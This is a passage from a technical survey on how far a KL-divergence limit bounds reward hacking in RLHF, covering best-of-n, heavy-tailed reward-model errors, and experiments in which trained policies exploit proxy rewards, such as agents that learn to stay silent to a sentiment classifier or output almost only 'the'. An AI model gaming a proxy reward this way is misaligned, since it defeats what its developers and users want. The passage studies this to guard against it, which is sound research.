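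Multiplying the average log-ratio per token by the average response length can also give the wrong divergence. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens and a log-ratio of 0.01 per token, and the other half have 1,900 tokens and 0.05 per token. Averaged over responses, the log-ratio per token is 0.03 and the length is 1,000 tokens, and their product is 30 nats. But the short responses total 1 nat each and the long ones 95, so the divergence is 48 nats. Summing the log-ratios within each response before averaging over responses avoids this error.

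An agent's transcript also contains text the agent did not write, such as user messages and tool output. Given the same transcript so far, this text has the same probability under either policy, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio, as the prompt probabilities do. The divergence therefore comes only from the agent's own tokens, summed over the whole run. An agent that writes 200 tokens in each of 50 turns, at 0.01 nats per token, is 100 nats from its reference policy.

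*Retaining by Doing* reports the divergence in the opposite direction, of the initial policy from the trained one, estimated on 100 examples. The two directions can differ greatly. Raising the probability of an error of size $M$ from one in a million to one half gives a divergence of 6.21 nats in the usual direction but only 0.69 nats in reverse. If $\sigma = M/2$, either direction gives a valid margin, because total variation distance is symmetric and Pinsker's inequality bounds it using either divergence. If $\sigma$ is smaller because the error is rare under the reference policy, the margin from the reversed divergence can be too small. In this example, the correct $\sigma$ is $0.19M$, so the reversed divergence gives a margin of $0.22M$, although the average error has risen by $0.5M$.

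The reference policy may also differ. *Target Policy Optimization* trains some of its models from scratch, so they have no original model to stay close to. Its GRPO baseline in those experiments penalizes divergence from the recent policy that generated the current batch of responses. Removing that penalty made training collapse when rewards were sparse. The penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference.

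Small divergences between successive checkpoints can produce a large divergence from the original policy. Suppose that the error is normally distributed and that each of ten rounds of training raises its mean by 1.41 standard deviations, which takes a divergence of 1 nat from that round's starting policy. After ten rounds the mean has risen by 14.1 standard deviations, and the final policy is 100 nats from the original one, although the ten rounds' divergences sum to only 10. Gao and colleagues likewise assume that the square roots of the divergences add up over repeated rounds of training on fresh human feedback.

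Finally, the KL estimate can be poor. The simplest method samples responses from the optimized policy and averages their log-ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that this estimate is right on average but varies a great deal and can even be negative. They replace the log-ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. The result is still right on average, never has a higher variance, and needs no additional passes through the models. In their tests on GPT-2, fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, it was the most stable of the methods they compared. Because the margin scales with the square root of the KL divergence, an estimate that is 20 percent too low makes the margin only about 11 percent too low.

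Many training libraries estimate the KL divergence with a formula John Schulman proposed, which adds the inverse of the probability ratio, minus one, to the log-ratio so that every term is nonnegative. This works for single tokens if their ratios stay near one, but not for whole responses. If the reference policy gives a sampled response $e^{10}$ times the probability the optimized policy does, that response alone contributes about 22,000 nats. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that a model trained with this estimator failed to learn Sudoku, and switched to half the squared log-ratio, which has the correct gradient but a different value from the KL divergence. For a policy whose responses all have a log-ratio of 10, the divergence is 10 nats and half the square is 50, so a developer can't use the logged penalty as the KL divergence when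 computing the margin.

### Margins from 0.02 to 100 nats

The table gives the margin for six divergences, first in units of $\sigma$ and then in units of the range width $M$, with $\sigma = M/2$. The second column gives the small divergence per token that adds up to each total over a response of 1,000 tokens.

| KL (nats) | Nats per token over 1,000 tokens | Margin in $\sigma$ | Margin in $M$ | Bretagnolle–Huber bound in $M$ |
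|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.99998 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |

With $\sigma = M/2$, the limit adds no information once the divergence exceeds 2 nats, or 0.002 nats per token for a 1,000-token response. The margin remains informative at larger divergences if $\sigma$ is much smaller than $M/2$, or if the error is sub-Gaussian but has no finite range.

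The last column uses an inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, which stays below $M$ at every finite divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, adding up the smaller of the two probabilities over all outcomes gives $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, and adding up the larger gives $1 + \mathrm{TV}$. The smaller times the larger is $P(z)Q(z)$ for each outcome, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$1 - \mathrm{TV}^2 \;\ge\; \left(\sum_z \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}\right)^{2}.$$

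The sum on the right is the average of $\sqrt{Q/P}$ under $P$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, which here is $-\mathrm{KL}/2$. The right-hand side is therefore at least $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; M\cdot\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; M\sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}}.$$

When the KL divergence exceeds 1.59 nats, this bound is tighter than the margin $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. The improvement is small, because the bound is already 97 percent of $M$ at 3 nats and 99.7 percent at 5.

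A better general inequality would not help much either. Suppose the error is $M$ on responses with total probability $e^{-K}$ under the reference policy and zero on all others. A policy that returns only these overrated responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy, is $K$ nats from it and has an exploited error of $M(1 - e^{-K})$. At 10 nats, that is more than 99.99 percent of $M$. A useful guarantee at this distance needs information about the error or the optimizer beyond the error's range and the divergence.

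### Best-of-n

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same proxy score. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the reference policy, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Best-of-$n$ returns the response with the largest of $n$ such values, which has density $nu^{n-1}$. Under this density the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is

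$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}\ln u = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Earlier papers used this as an exact formula. Mroueh recounts that Beirami and colleagues showed it is only an upper bound for a finite set of responses with distinct scores. Mroueh extended the proof to rewards that give several responses the same score, and showed that the formula is exact when the scores have a continuous distribution.

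Tied scores can lower the divergence considerably. Suppose an automatic check accepts a quarter of the responses to every prompt, and best-of-16 returns a random accepted response if it finds one. It finds one 99 percent of the time, and its divergence is 1.32 nats instead of the 1.84 that the formula gives. The divergence never exceeds $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats, however large $n$ is.

For distinct scores, the divergence reaches 2 nats between $n = 19$ and $n = 20$. A developer who knows only the error's range therefore gets no guarantee from the square-root limit for best-of-20 or larger. With normally distributed errors, the margin stays close to the exploited error for larger $n$, as it did for best-of-16. The next table adds best-of-4 and best-of-1,000, again for selection on the error alone.

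| $n$ | KL (nats) | Expected largest error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | $1.03\sigma$ | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 16 | 1.84 | $1.77\sigma$ | $1.92\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | $3.24\sigma$ | $3.44\sigma$ |

The margin is 10 percent above the expected largest error for $n = 4$ and 6 percent above it for $n = 1{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues give an example from one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100, at about 3.6 nats, returned a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The proxy score rose by 0.66 while the gold score fell by 0.82, so the error was 1.48 larger for the second response. These are single draws, and the gold score on this prompt rose again at larger $n$, to 0.55 for best-of-30,000. The smooth rise and fall of the gold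 score appears only after averaging over many prompts.

With normal errors, the exploited error of best-of-$n$ keeps growing as $n$ increases. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, show that random noise in the selection can stop this growth. To protect the private data behind the reward model, they add Gumbel noise to each score before choosing the highest. As $n$ grows, the resulting policy approaches the exact solution to the penalized objective, with $\beta$ equal to the scale of the noise. If the error is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exploited error approaches $\sigma^2/\beta$. For $\sigma = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.25$, this is 0.49. If only the error varies between responses, the limiting policy is 0.98 nats from the reference policy, where the margin is also 0.49.

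### When the limit certifies a true gain

The limit guarantees that the true reward has risen if the proxy gain exceeds the margin. Write $G$ for the proxy gain, $K$ for the divergence, and $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_r$ for the sub-Gaussian parameters of the error and of the proxy reward. The condition is

$$G > \sigma_e\sqrt{2K}.$$

Reducing $K$ lowers the margin, but it also lowers the largest possible proxy gain, which is $\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$. Let $\eta = G/(\sigma_r\sqrt{2K})$ be the fraction of this maximum that the optimizer achieved. Dividing both sides of the condition by $\sigma_r\sqrt{2K}$ leaves

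$$\eta > \frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_r}.$$

The divergence now appears only through $\eta$. If the proxy gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, $\eta$ stays constant. A policy that fails the condition at 10 nats therefore also fails it at 0.1 nats, where its margin and proxy gain are both ten times smaller.

An optimizer that uses more divergence than necessary has a lower $\eta$. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either reward. If reinforcement learning needs four times the divergence of best-of-$n$ for the same proxy gain, its $\eta$ is half as large, and $\sigma_e$ must also be half as large to meet the condition. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends toward nearby solutions, which have a smaller margin than more distant solutions with the same proxy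 gain.

The condition is hard to meet when the reward comes from an automatic check that accepts or rejects each response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies this kind of training and assumes that the check accepts every correct response. The error is then 1 for an incorrect response that passes and 0 for all others. The proxy reward and the error both have a range width of 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma_e = \sigma_r = 1/2$. Their ratio is 1, and the condition can never hold because $\eta$ cannot exceed 1. A developer who knows only that both rewards are 0 or 1 can't certify an improvement this way at any divergence.

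A developer who has an upper bound on how often the reference policy produces accepted errors can use a smaller $\sigma_e$. Suppose the check accepts a quarter of the reference policy's responses to every prompt, and training raises this to 100 percent, for a proxy gain of 0.75. If training keeps the relative probabilities of the accepted responses, the divergence is 1.39 nats, and the condition requires $\sigma_e$ to be below 0.45. By the Kearns–Saul formula, accepted errors can then make up as much as 15 percent of the reference policy's responses. If training reaches the same acceptance rate at 10 nats, $\sigma_e$ has to be below 0.17, and accepted errors have to be rarer than about one in 50 million responses. The exact two-outcome bound relaxes this to about one in 1.3 million, which is still hard to establish by checking samples.

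A developer cannot determine $\sigma_e$ from training data. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of training, including every response, score and gradient, has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are errors. This is because correctness affects the record only through the check, which gives the same result in both cases. The record does determine the proxy gain and the divergence, but bounding $\sigma_e$ requires correctness labels from another source, such as an expert audit of some accepted responses.

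Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normal, and let $\rho = \sigma_e/\sigma_r$. The exact solution to the penalized objective has $\eta = 1$, so the limit guarantees that at least a share $1 - \rho$ of the proxy gain is true gain. The actual share is $1 - \rho^2$, because optimization raises the true reward and the error in proportion to their variances. With $\rho = 0.5$, the guaranteed share is 50 percent and the actual share is 75 percent. With $\rho = 0.8$, they are 20 and 36 percent.

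Gao and colleagues derive a similar division for an optimizer that selects on the proxy score, and observe that under this model the gold score should never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall in their experiments, so the model cannot describe those errors at high scores. Their fitted curves point the same way. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, they fit the gold score as

$$d(\alpha - \beta d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

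with separate constants for each method (this $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the penalty coefficient). If the proxy score rises in a straight line $ad$, the exploited error for best-of-$n$ is $(a - \alpha)d + \beta d^2$. The second term is proportional to the KL divergence itself, so for a large enough $d$ the sum exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2}\,d$ whatever $\sigma$ is. The curve for reinforcement learning has an extra term $\beta d\ln d$, with the same result. Sub-Gaussian error would therefore make both curves impossible at large divergences.

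This doesn't show that the errors in these experiments have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The best-of-$n$ measurements stop near $d = 3.2$, and the limit holds for all of them if $\sigma$ is large enough. Gao and colleagues also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which bends slightly below a straight line for best-of-$n$. But a developer who chooses $\sigma$ to fit exploited error measured at a few nats has no reason to expect it to be large enough at 100 nats.

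### A small divergence from a predictive base model

Cohen and colleagues argue that a small KL divergence from a model trained to imitate people does not imply a small divergence from the people, although developers often treat the KL penalty as a way to keep behaviour close to human behaviour. Suppose people never take a certain action and the model takes it 1 percent of the time. The people's divergence from the model is only 0.01 nats, and this is the divergence that training on human text makes small. But a policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people.

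Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis about the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. If an event is simple to describe and has never occurred in the data, then for each hypothesis there is another that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and afterwards predicts actions that earn a nearly maximal reward. Both hypotheses fit the existing data equally well, so if the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the predictor gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. A policy that switches to these actions after the event therefore has a divergence of at most $\Delta\ln 2$ nats from the predictor.

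For $\Delta = 30$ this is 21 nats in total, however long the agent acts afterwards. The extra length covers descriptions of the event, the reward and a target score, plus a small constant. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

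Their experiment tests part of this argument on a language model. An agent plays a teacher talking with a student, and its reward is a sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies are. Mixtral, an openly available language model, is the base policy and also writes the student's replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as a neutral 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of these rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, they used almost the whole budget to move towards silence, with moderate success. GPT-3.5 judged the base model the better teacher in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents.

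Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once an agent had established a pattern of empty replies, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer with the same total budget, empty replies became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the divergence per token fell. They therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence. They also note that, with a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always produce a behaviour that the base model shows in one of 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence.

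The experiment supports the claim that a policy can redirect a predictive model towards a simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence. It does not confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is not a Solomonoff predictor. The theoretical argument also relies on a behaviour being simple because it is optimal, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not why silence was simple.

The best reply is that the square-root limit does not require a base model that resembles people. Both the divergence and $\sigma$ are defined relative to the base model as it is, including anything it does that no person would. At 10 nats the margin for bounded error is $2.2M$, so the limit already allows for behaviour as bad as Cohen and colleagues observed. The limit does give protection when the total divergence is small. If the base model shows some bad behaviour in one response in 1,000, a policy within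 0.01 nats can show it in at most 0.8 percent of responses, and a policy within 0.1 nats in at most 3.7 percent. Developers can also estimate how common the behaviour is by sampling from the base model, which they could not do with hypothetical people in the same situation.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, a small divergence keeps a rare behaviour rare but does not determine whether training makes it more or less common. Second, Moya and colleagues show that no correction that uses only the policy and the check, including KL regularization, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. If either of two groups of accepted responses could be the correct one, a correction that helps in one case does harm in the other.

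The other weakness is more serious for agents that act for a long time. The limit compares two policies on the same distribution of prompts, but the policy in Cohen and colleagues' theorem can behave exactly like the base model until an event that has never occurred before. A developer who measures its divergence on familiar prompts before that event will find zero. The reply therefore works for situations that the developer can sample in advance. In new situations, the developer can't use past data to determine either the divergence or how often the base model behaves badly.

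Cohen and colleagues also find that limiting the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence would be worse. Even with a perfectly trustworthy base policy, the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, which are the ones they want to avoid. A finite KL divergence at least excludes anything the base policy never does.

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities sum to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains the true model of the person, no action is more probable under this base policy than under the person. A policy's divergence from the person is then never larger than its divergence from the base policy,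 so keeping it within 10 nats of the base policy also keeps it within 10 nats of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute this base policy for a language model. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

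## Measured tails of reward models

Every margin so far requires a finite $\sigma$, and a heavy-tailed error has none. Kwa and colleagues proved that a heavy-tailed proxy reward can be made arbitrarily high at arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their theorem assumes only a heavy tail, so it applies to the error too. Whether the square-root limit holds in practice therefore depends on how the errors of real reward models are distributed.

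### A large average error at almost no divergence

The proof picks a threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of errors above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. On each side of the threshold, the relative probabilities stay the same. The errors above $t$ then add at least $c/t \times t = c$ to the average, however large $t$ is. If $q(t)$ is the reference probability of an error above $t$, the divergence is

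$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{c}{t},\,q(t)\right) \;\le\; \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{q(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. For an exponential tail, $\ln(1/q(t))$ equals $t$ and the divergence stays near $c$. For a standard normal error, the divergence grows roughly like $ct/2$.

Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and standard deviation is 0.87. With $c = 10$, the construction gives the following policies.

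| $t$ | Probability above $t$, reference | Probability above $t$, new policy | KL (nats) | Exploited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15.0 |

If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, an increase of 15 would take 150 nats. The exploited error stops at 15 here only because $c$ is fixed. If the policy instead moves a probability of $t^{-0.8}$ above the threshold, the average error grows without limit as $t$ grows, while the divergence goes to zero.

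If the true reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, the square-root limit applies to it, and these policies, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, can change its average by at most 0.20. Nearly all of their proxy gain of about 15 is then exploited error.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. An optimizer that learns from samples would almost never encounter the one-in-a-trillion responses in the third row by chance. Kwa and colleagues think that the divergence and the proxy reward would more likely both grow during training with a penalty.

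They ran two experiments with artificial errors. In the first, they drew up to 65,536 samples, each with a true reward and an independent error from known distributions, and selected the sample with the highest sum. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising as the number of draws grew. With lognormal or Student t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then fell. In five of the six combinations of distributions, the fall began at around 100 to 1,000 draws, a KL divergence of about 4 to 6 nats. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never raised the true reward noticeably.

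In the second experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training code adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward passed $10^9$. Training could exploit this error because it grew with the count, so each additional "the" raised the proxy reward even before any extreme responses had appeared. They caution that the outcome depends on the training settings.

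### Reward scores under ordinary sampling

Kwa and colleagues looked for such tails in two reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of at most 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

They judged the tails with three kinds of plot. A normal probability plot sets the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution, so normal scores form a straight line. An exponential probability plot does the same for the exponential distribution, the borderline case in the theorem. A light upper tail bends downwards on this plot, and a heavy one keeps getting steeper.

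The third plot shows the Hill estimator, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between each of the $k$ largest scores and the next largest:

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

$H_k$ settles near $1/a$ over a range of $k$ if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls like $x^{-a}$, but it keeps drifting as $k$ changes if the tail is light.

| Scores | Normal plot | Exponential plot | Hill estimator |
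|---|---|---|---|
| Starling, Llama responses | Roughly straight, with a left skew | Bends downwards | Does not settle |
| Starling, random tokens | Heavier than normal | Fits a light or a heavy tail, with one outlier | About 0.20 in one range, unstable elsewhere |
| Pythia, random tokens | Roughly straight | – | – |

The Llama responses are the more relevant test, because $\sigma$ depends on the reference policy and no developer starts from a policy that outputs random tokens. All three plots for these responses indicate a light tail. But each response began from five random tokens instead of a user's request, so the sample differs from a chat model's ordinary output.

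The result for Starling on random tokens is ambiguous. Its Hill estimate of 0.20 would imply a power law with $a = 5$, which is heavy enough for the theorem. But an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed by this definition, gives an estimate of 0.18 from the top 1 percent of scores. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though it has no effect on an optimizer. Adding 5 to the exponential scores roughly halves the estimate, to 0.095. A value near 0.20 is therefore weak evidence either way, and Kwa and colleagues interpret it as consistent with a light tail.

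*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also reports Hill estimates, but it uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense. Hsu and colleagues rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the estimator to the gap between each score and 1, so a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. Across 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each, they found tails ranging from light to heavy. Since every rescaled score lies in $[0,1]$, the rescaled reward is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1/2$ for all 500 prompts. The estimates show that the shape of the upper tail varies greatly between prompts, which a pooled plot does not show. They are noisy, however, because with 1,024 responses the method uses only the top 32 scores, which implies a relative standard error of about 18 percent at best. Hsu and colleagues also warn that scores with several separate peaks can distort the estimates.

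A sample of 16,000 responses covers events down to a probability of about 1 in 16,000. A policy can make an event that rare certain with a KL divergence of 9.7 nats. The plots contain no direct evidence about rarer events. Suppose that errors are normal except in one response in 100,000, where they follow the power law from the first table. A sample of 16,000 has an 85 percent chance of containing none of these responses, and its plots would then look normal. But the error would still be heavy-tailed, and a policy at 0.031 nats could raise the average error by 15.

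### Searching for high-scoring sequences

Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, Kwa and colleagues also ran the automated search mentioned earlier, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.2377 with Starling, but it was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that returning it 1 percent of the time takes $0.01\,(\ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35$ nats.

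The paper gives the gain in average reward as $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) = 0.02571$, but this product is 0.0190. The figure of 0.02571 is correct if the base model's average score is $-0.3329$, so the paper is probably missing a minus sign. Its formula for the divergence also has a sign error, but the value of 13.35 nats is correct. Neither error affects the conclusion. With normally distributed scores, a policy with this divergence could raise the average by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

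A sequence this improbable would have to score more than 1,300 points above average to raise the average reward by one point at a KL divergence of one nat. The search found no score close to that, which is evidence against extreme scores on sequences that this method can find. It is much weaker evidence about errors that many different responses share. Kwa and colleagues add that a stronger search might find higher scores.

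### Heavy tails built on purpose

Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them. They trained a proxy reward model with half a billion parameters on human preference data and replaced each score $r$ with

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa \in \{1, 6, 8, 10\}.$$

The transformation keeps the order of the scores but stretches the extremes. With $\kappa = 8$, a score of 1 stays at 1, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. If the original scores are normal, $\kappa = 2$ gives an exponential tail and any larger $\kappa$ gives a heavy tail.

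They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the transformed scores for up to 1,500 steps of GRPO. Every 10 steps they evaluated it on 128 new prompts with a stronger reward model, which they call the gold reward. With a KL penalty and $\kappa$ above 1, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold score rose and then collapsed. The gap between the two widened as $\kappa$ increased. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead of transforming them gave the same pattern.

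The second half of the experiment replaced the KL penalty with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha-1},$$

which approaches KL as $\alpha$ goes to 1. It averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so a few responses with enormous ratios can dominate it. The policy at $t = 10{,}000$ in the first table has a KL divergence of only 0.020, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is 13.8. For a family of distributions that includes many heavy-tailed ones, Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite Rényi divergence keeps the gain in average reward finite. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off.

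The comparison somewhat disadvantages KL because the penalty coefficient was 1 in every run. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so the same coefficient penalizes a policy more heavily at higher orders. A larger KL coefficient might have prevented part of the collapse. The experiment still shows that stretching a reward model's extreme scores can make KL-penalized training fail, even though the order of the scores doesn't change.

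In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked a reward model by training a policy to find token sequences that the model overrates, whether or not they form readable text. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's score kept rising as the divergence grew, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, both scores rose together and levelled off. The attacked model's scores also had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty, where their empirical moment-generating function grew faster than that of a normal distribution.

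The scores Zhang and colleagues measured are evidence that badly overrated sequences exist and that training can reach them. But they measured those scores under policies trained to attack the reward model, while the theorem's sub-Gaussian condition concerns the reference policy, which may give those sequences negligible probability. The scores are therefore not evidence that the error is heavy-tailed in the theorem's sense.

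### Bounded in principle, with a large sigma

A model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so its reward is bounded and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to that point. The square-root limit therefore always holds for some finite $\sigma$, but its practical value depends on how large $\sigma$ is.

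Suppose we cap the power-law error from the first table at 1,000. This changes the standard deviation very little, because it affects only one response in a billion. But by the tail bound in the proof of the converse, an error of 1,000 with that probability requires a $\sigma$ of at least 155, about 180 times the standard deviation. The error was also bounded in the experiment with "the", because the responses had at most 256 tokens. With a range of $10^9$, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma = 5\times10^8$, so the margin at half a nat is 500 million points.

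A plot that looks normal down to a probability of 1 in 16,000 can't rule out a large $\sigma$ of this kind. It can support a moderate $\sigma$ at low divergences if the developer assumes that the tail beyond the sample isn't much worse.

### From the reward's tail to the error's tail

All of these measurements are of the reward, but the limit depends on the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed reward strong evidence that the error is also light-tailed. The exception would be a heavy-tailed true reward and a heavy-tailed error that cancel each other, which they do not expect in practice.

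When a reward model gives an ordinary score to an extremely harmful response, a large positive error cancels a very negative true reward, so a plot of scores would not show either one. The heaviness of the true reward's lower tail depends on the task. The tail may be light for a chat model that summarizes letters, but Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns, which would be the true reward of a trading agent, are known to be heavy-tailed.

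In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored the same responses with a proxy and a trusted "gold" reward, so the error can be examined directly. The gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on up to 300,000 comparisons that it labelled. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and measured both rewards for best-of-$n$, up to a divergence of 8 nats.

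They plotted the distribution of the gold reward for four of these prompts. All four were skewed to the left, with skewness between $-0.75$ and $-0.22$, and one, a creative-writing prompt, also had clearly heavier tails than a normal distribution, with an excess kurtosis of 1.19. A left skew means that unusually bad responses lie further from the average than unusually good ones. This is unfavourable because the proxy overrates those bad responses unless it also gives them low scores. The skew also makes the standard deviation of the gold reward too small to be a valid $\sigma$ for its lower tail. The plots don't show how low the proxies scored the bad responses, so they don't settle how heavy the tail of the error is.

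Aouad and colleagues also provide an indirect test of the gold reward's upper tail. In their model, the gold rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a proxy trained on $M$ comparisons has information about at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ is relevant to a given prompt. Even perfect selection among these can't beat their maximum, so the true gain at $K$ nats is at most

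$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

For $M = 300{,}000$ and $p = 1$, the second term takes over at 13.3 nats. Any proxy gain above this ceiling is exploited error.

The square root comes from the normal tail. With an exponential tail, the largest reward would grow like $\ln M$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, the two formulas fit the highest gold score at each $M$ almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.992 for the square root and 0.990 for the plain logarithm). With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fits slightly better. For the two larger proxies trained on noiseless labels, the square root fits significantly better. This is modest evidence that the gold reward's upper tail is closer to normal than to exponential, but exploited error depends on the lower tail.

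### Normal errors can still make optimization harmful

Even a confirmed normal tail would not guarantee that the true reward rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens if it is unbounded, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They infer that if the rewards were light-tailed in the experiments where Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, the error must have depended on the true reward. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models do not.

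In the paper's example of dependence, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between $-1$ and $1$, and zero otherwise, so $\sigma = 2$ is valid. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then returns responses with true rewards in this range, because large errors cause high scores far more often than large true rewards do. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but it is 1, because responses with true rewards near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. Either way, the true reward stops improving while the proxy reward grows without bound.

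Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same effect for problems whose answers can be checked. Suppose a reward model's scores are normal for correct answers, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and normal for incorrect ones, with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Best-of-$n$ succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. The best incorrect answer catches up at roughly

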